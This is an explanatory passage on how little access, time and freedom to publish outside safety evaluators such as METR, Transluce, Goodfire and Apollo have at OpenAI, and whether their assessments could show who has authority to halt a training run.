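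OpenAI gives outside evaluators much less access than its employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale as saying that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will study a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

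Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could exclude the evidence most needed to map authority, such as an engineer's account of who told him to restart a run. But Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

Evaluators also need enough time to understand what they see. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others can check the length of the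 visits and what the investigators wrote in their own report.

Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments is meant to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. They may therefore reveal little about who can stop a run. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices, so it could in principle report whether someone overruled a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that federal AI law include embedded evaluators. At OpenAI, the most promising assessment for an authority map is a follow-up that Transluce hopes to carry out in early 2027. OpenAI intends to share information for it on how test results affect decisions to release models.
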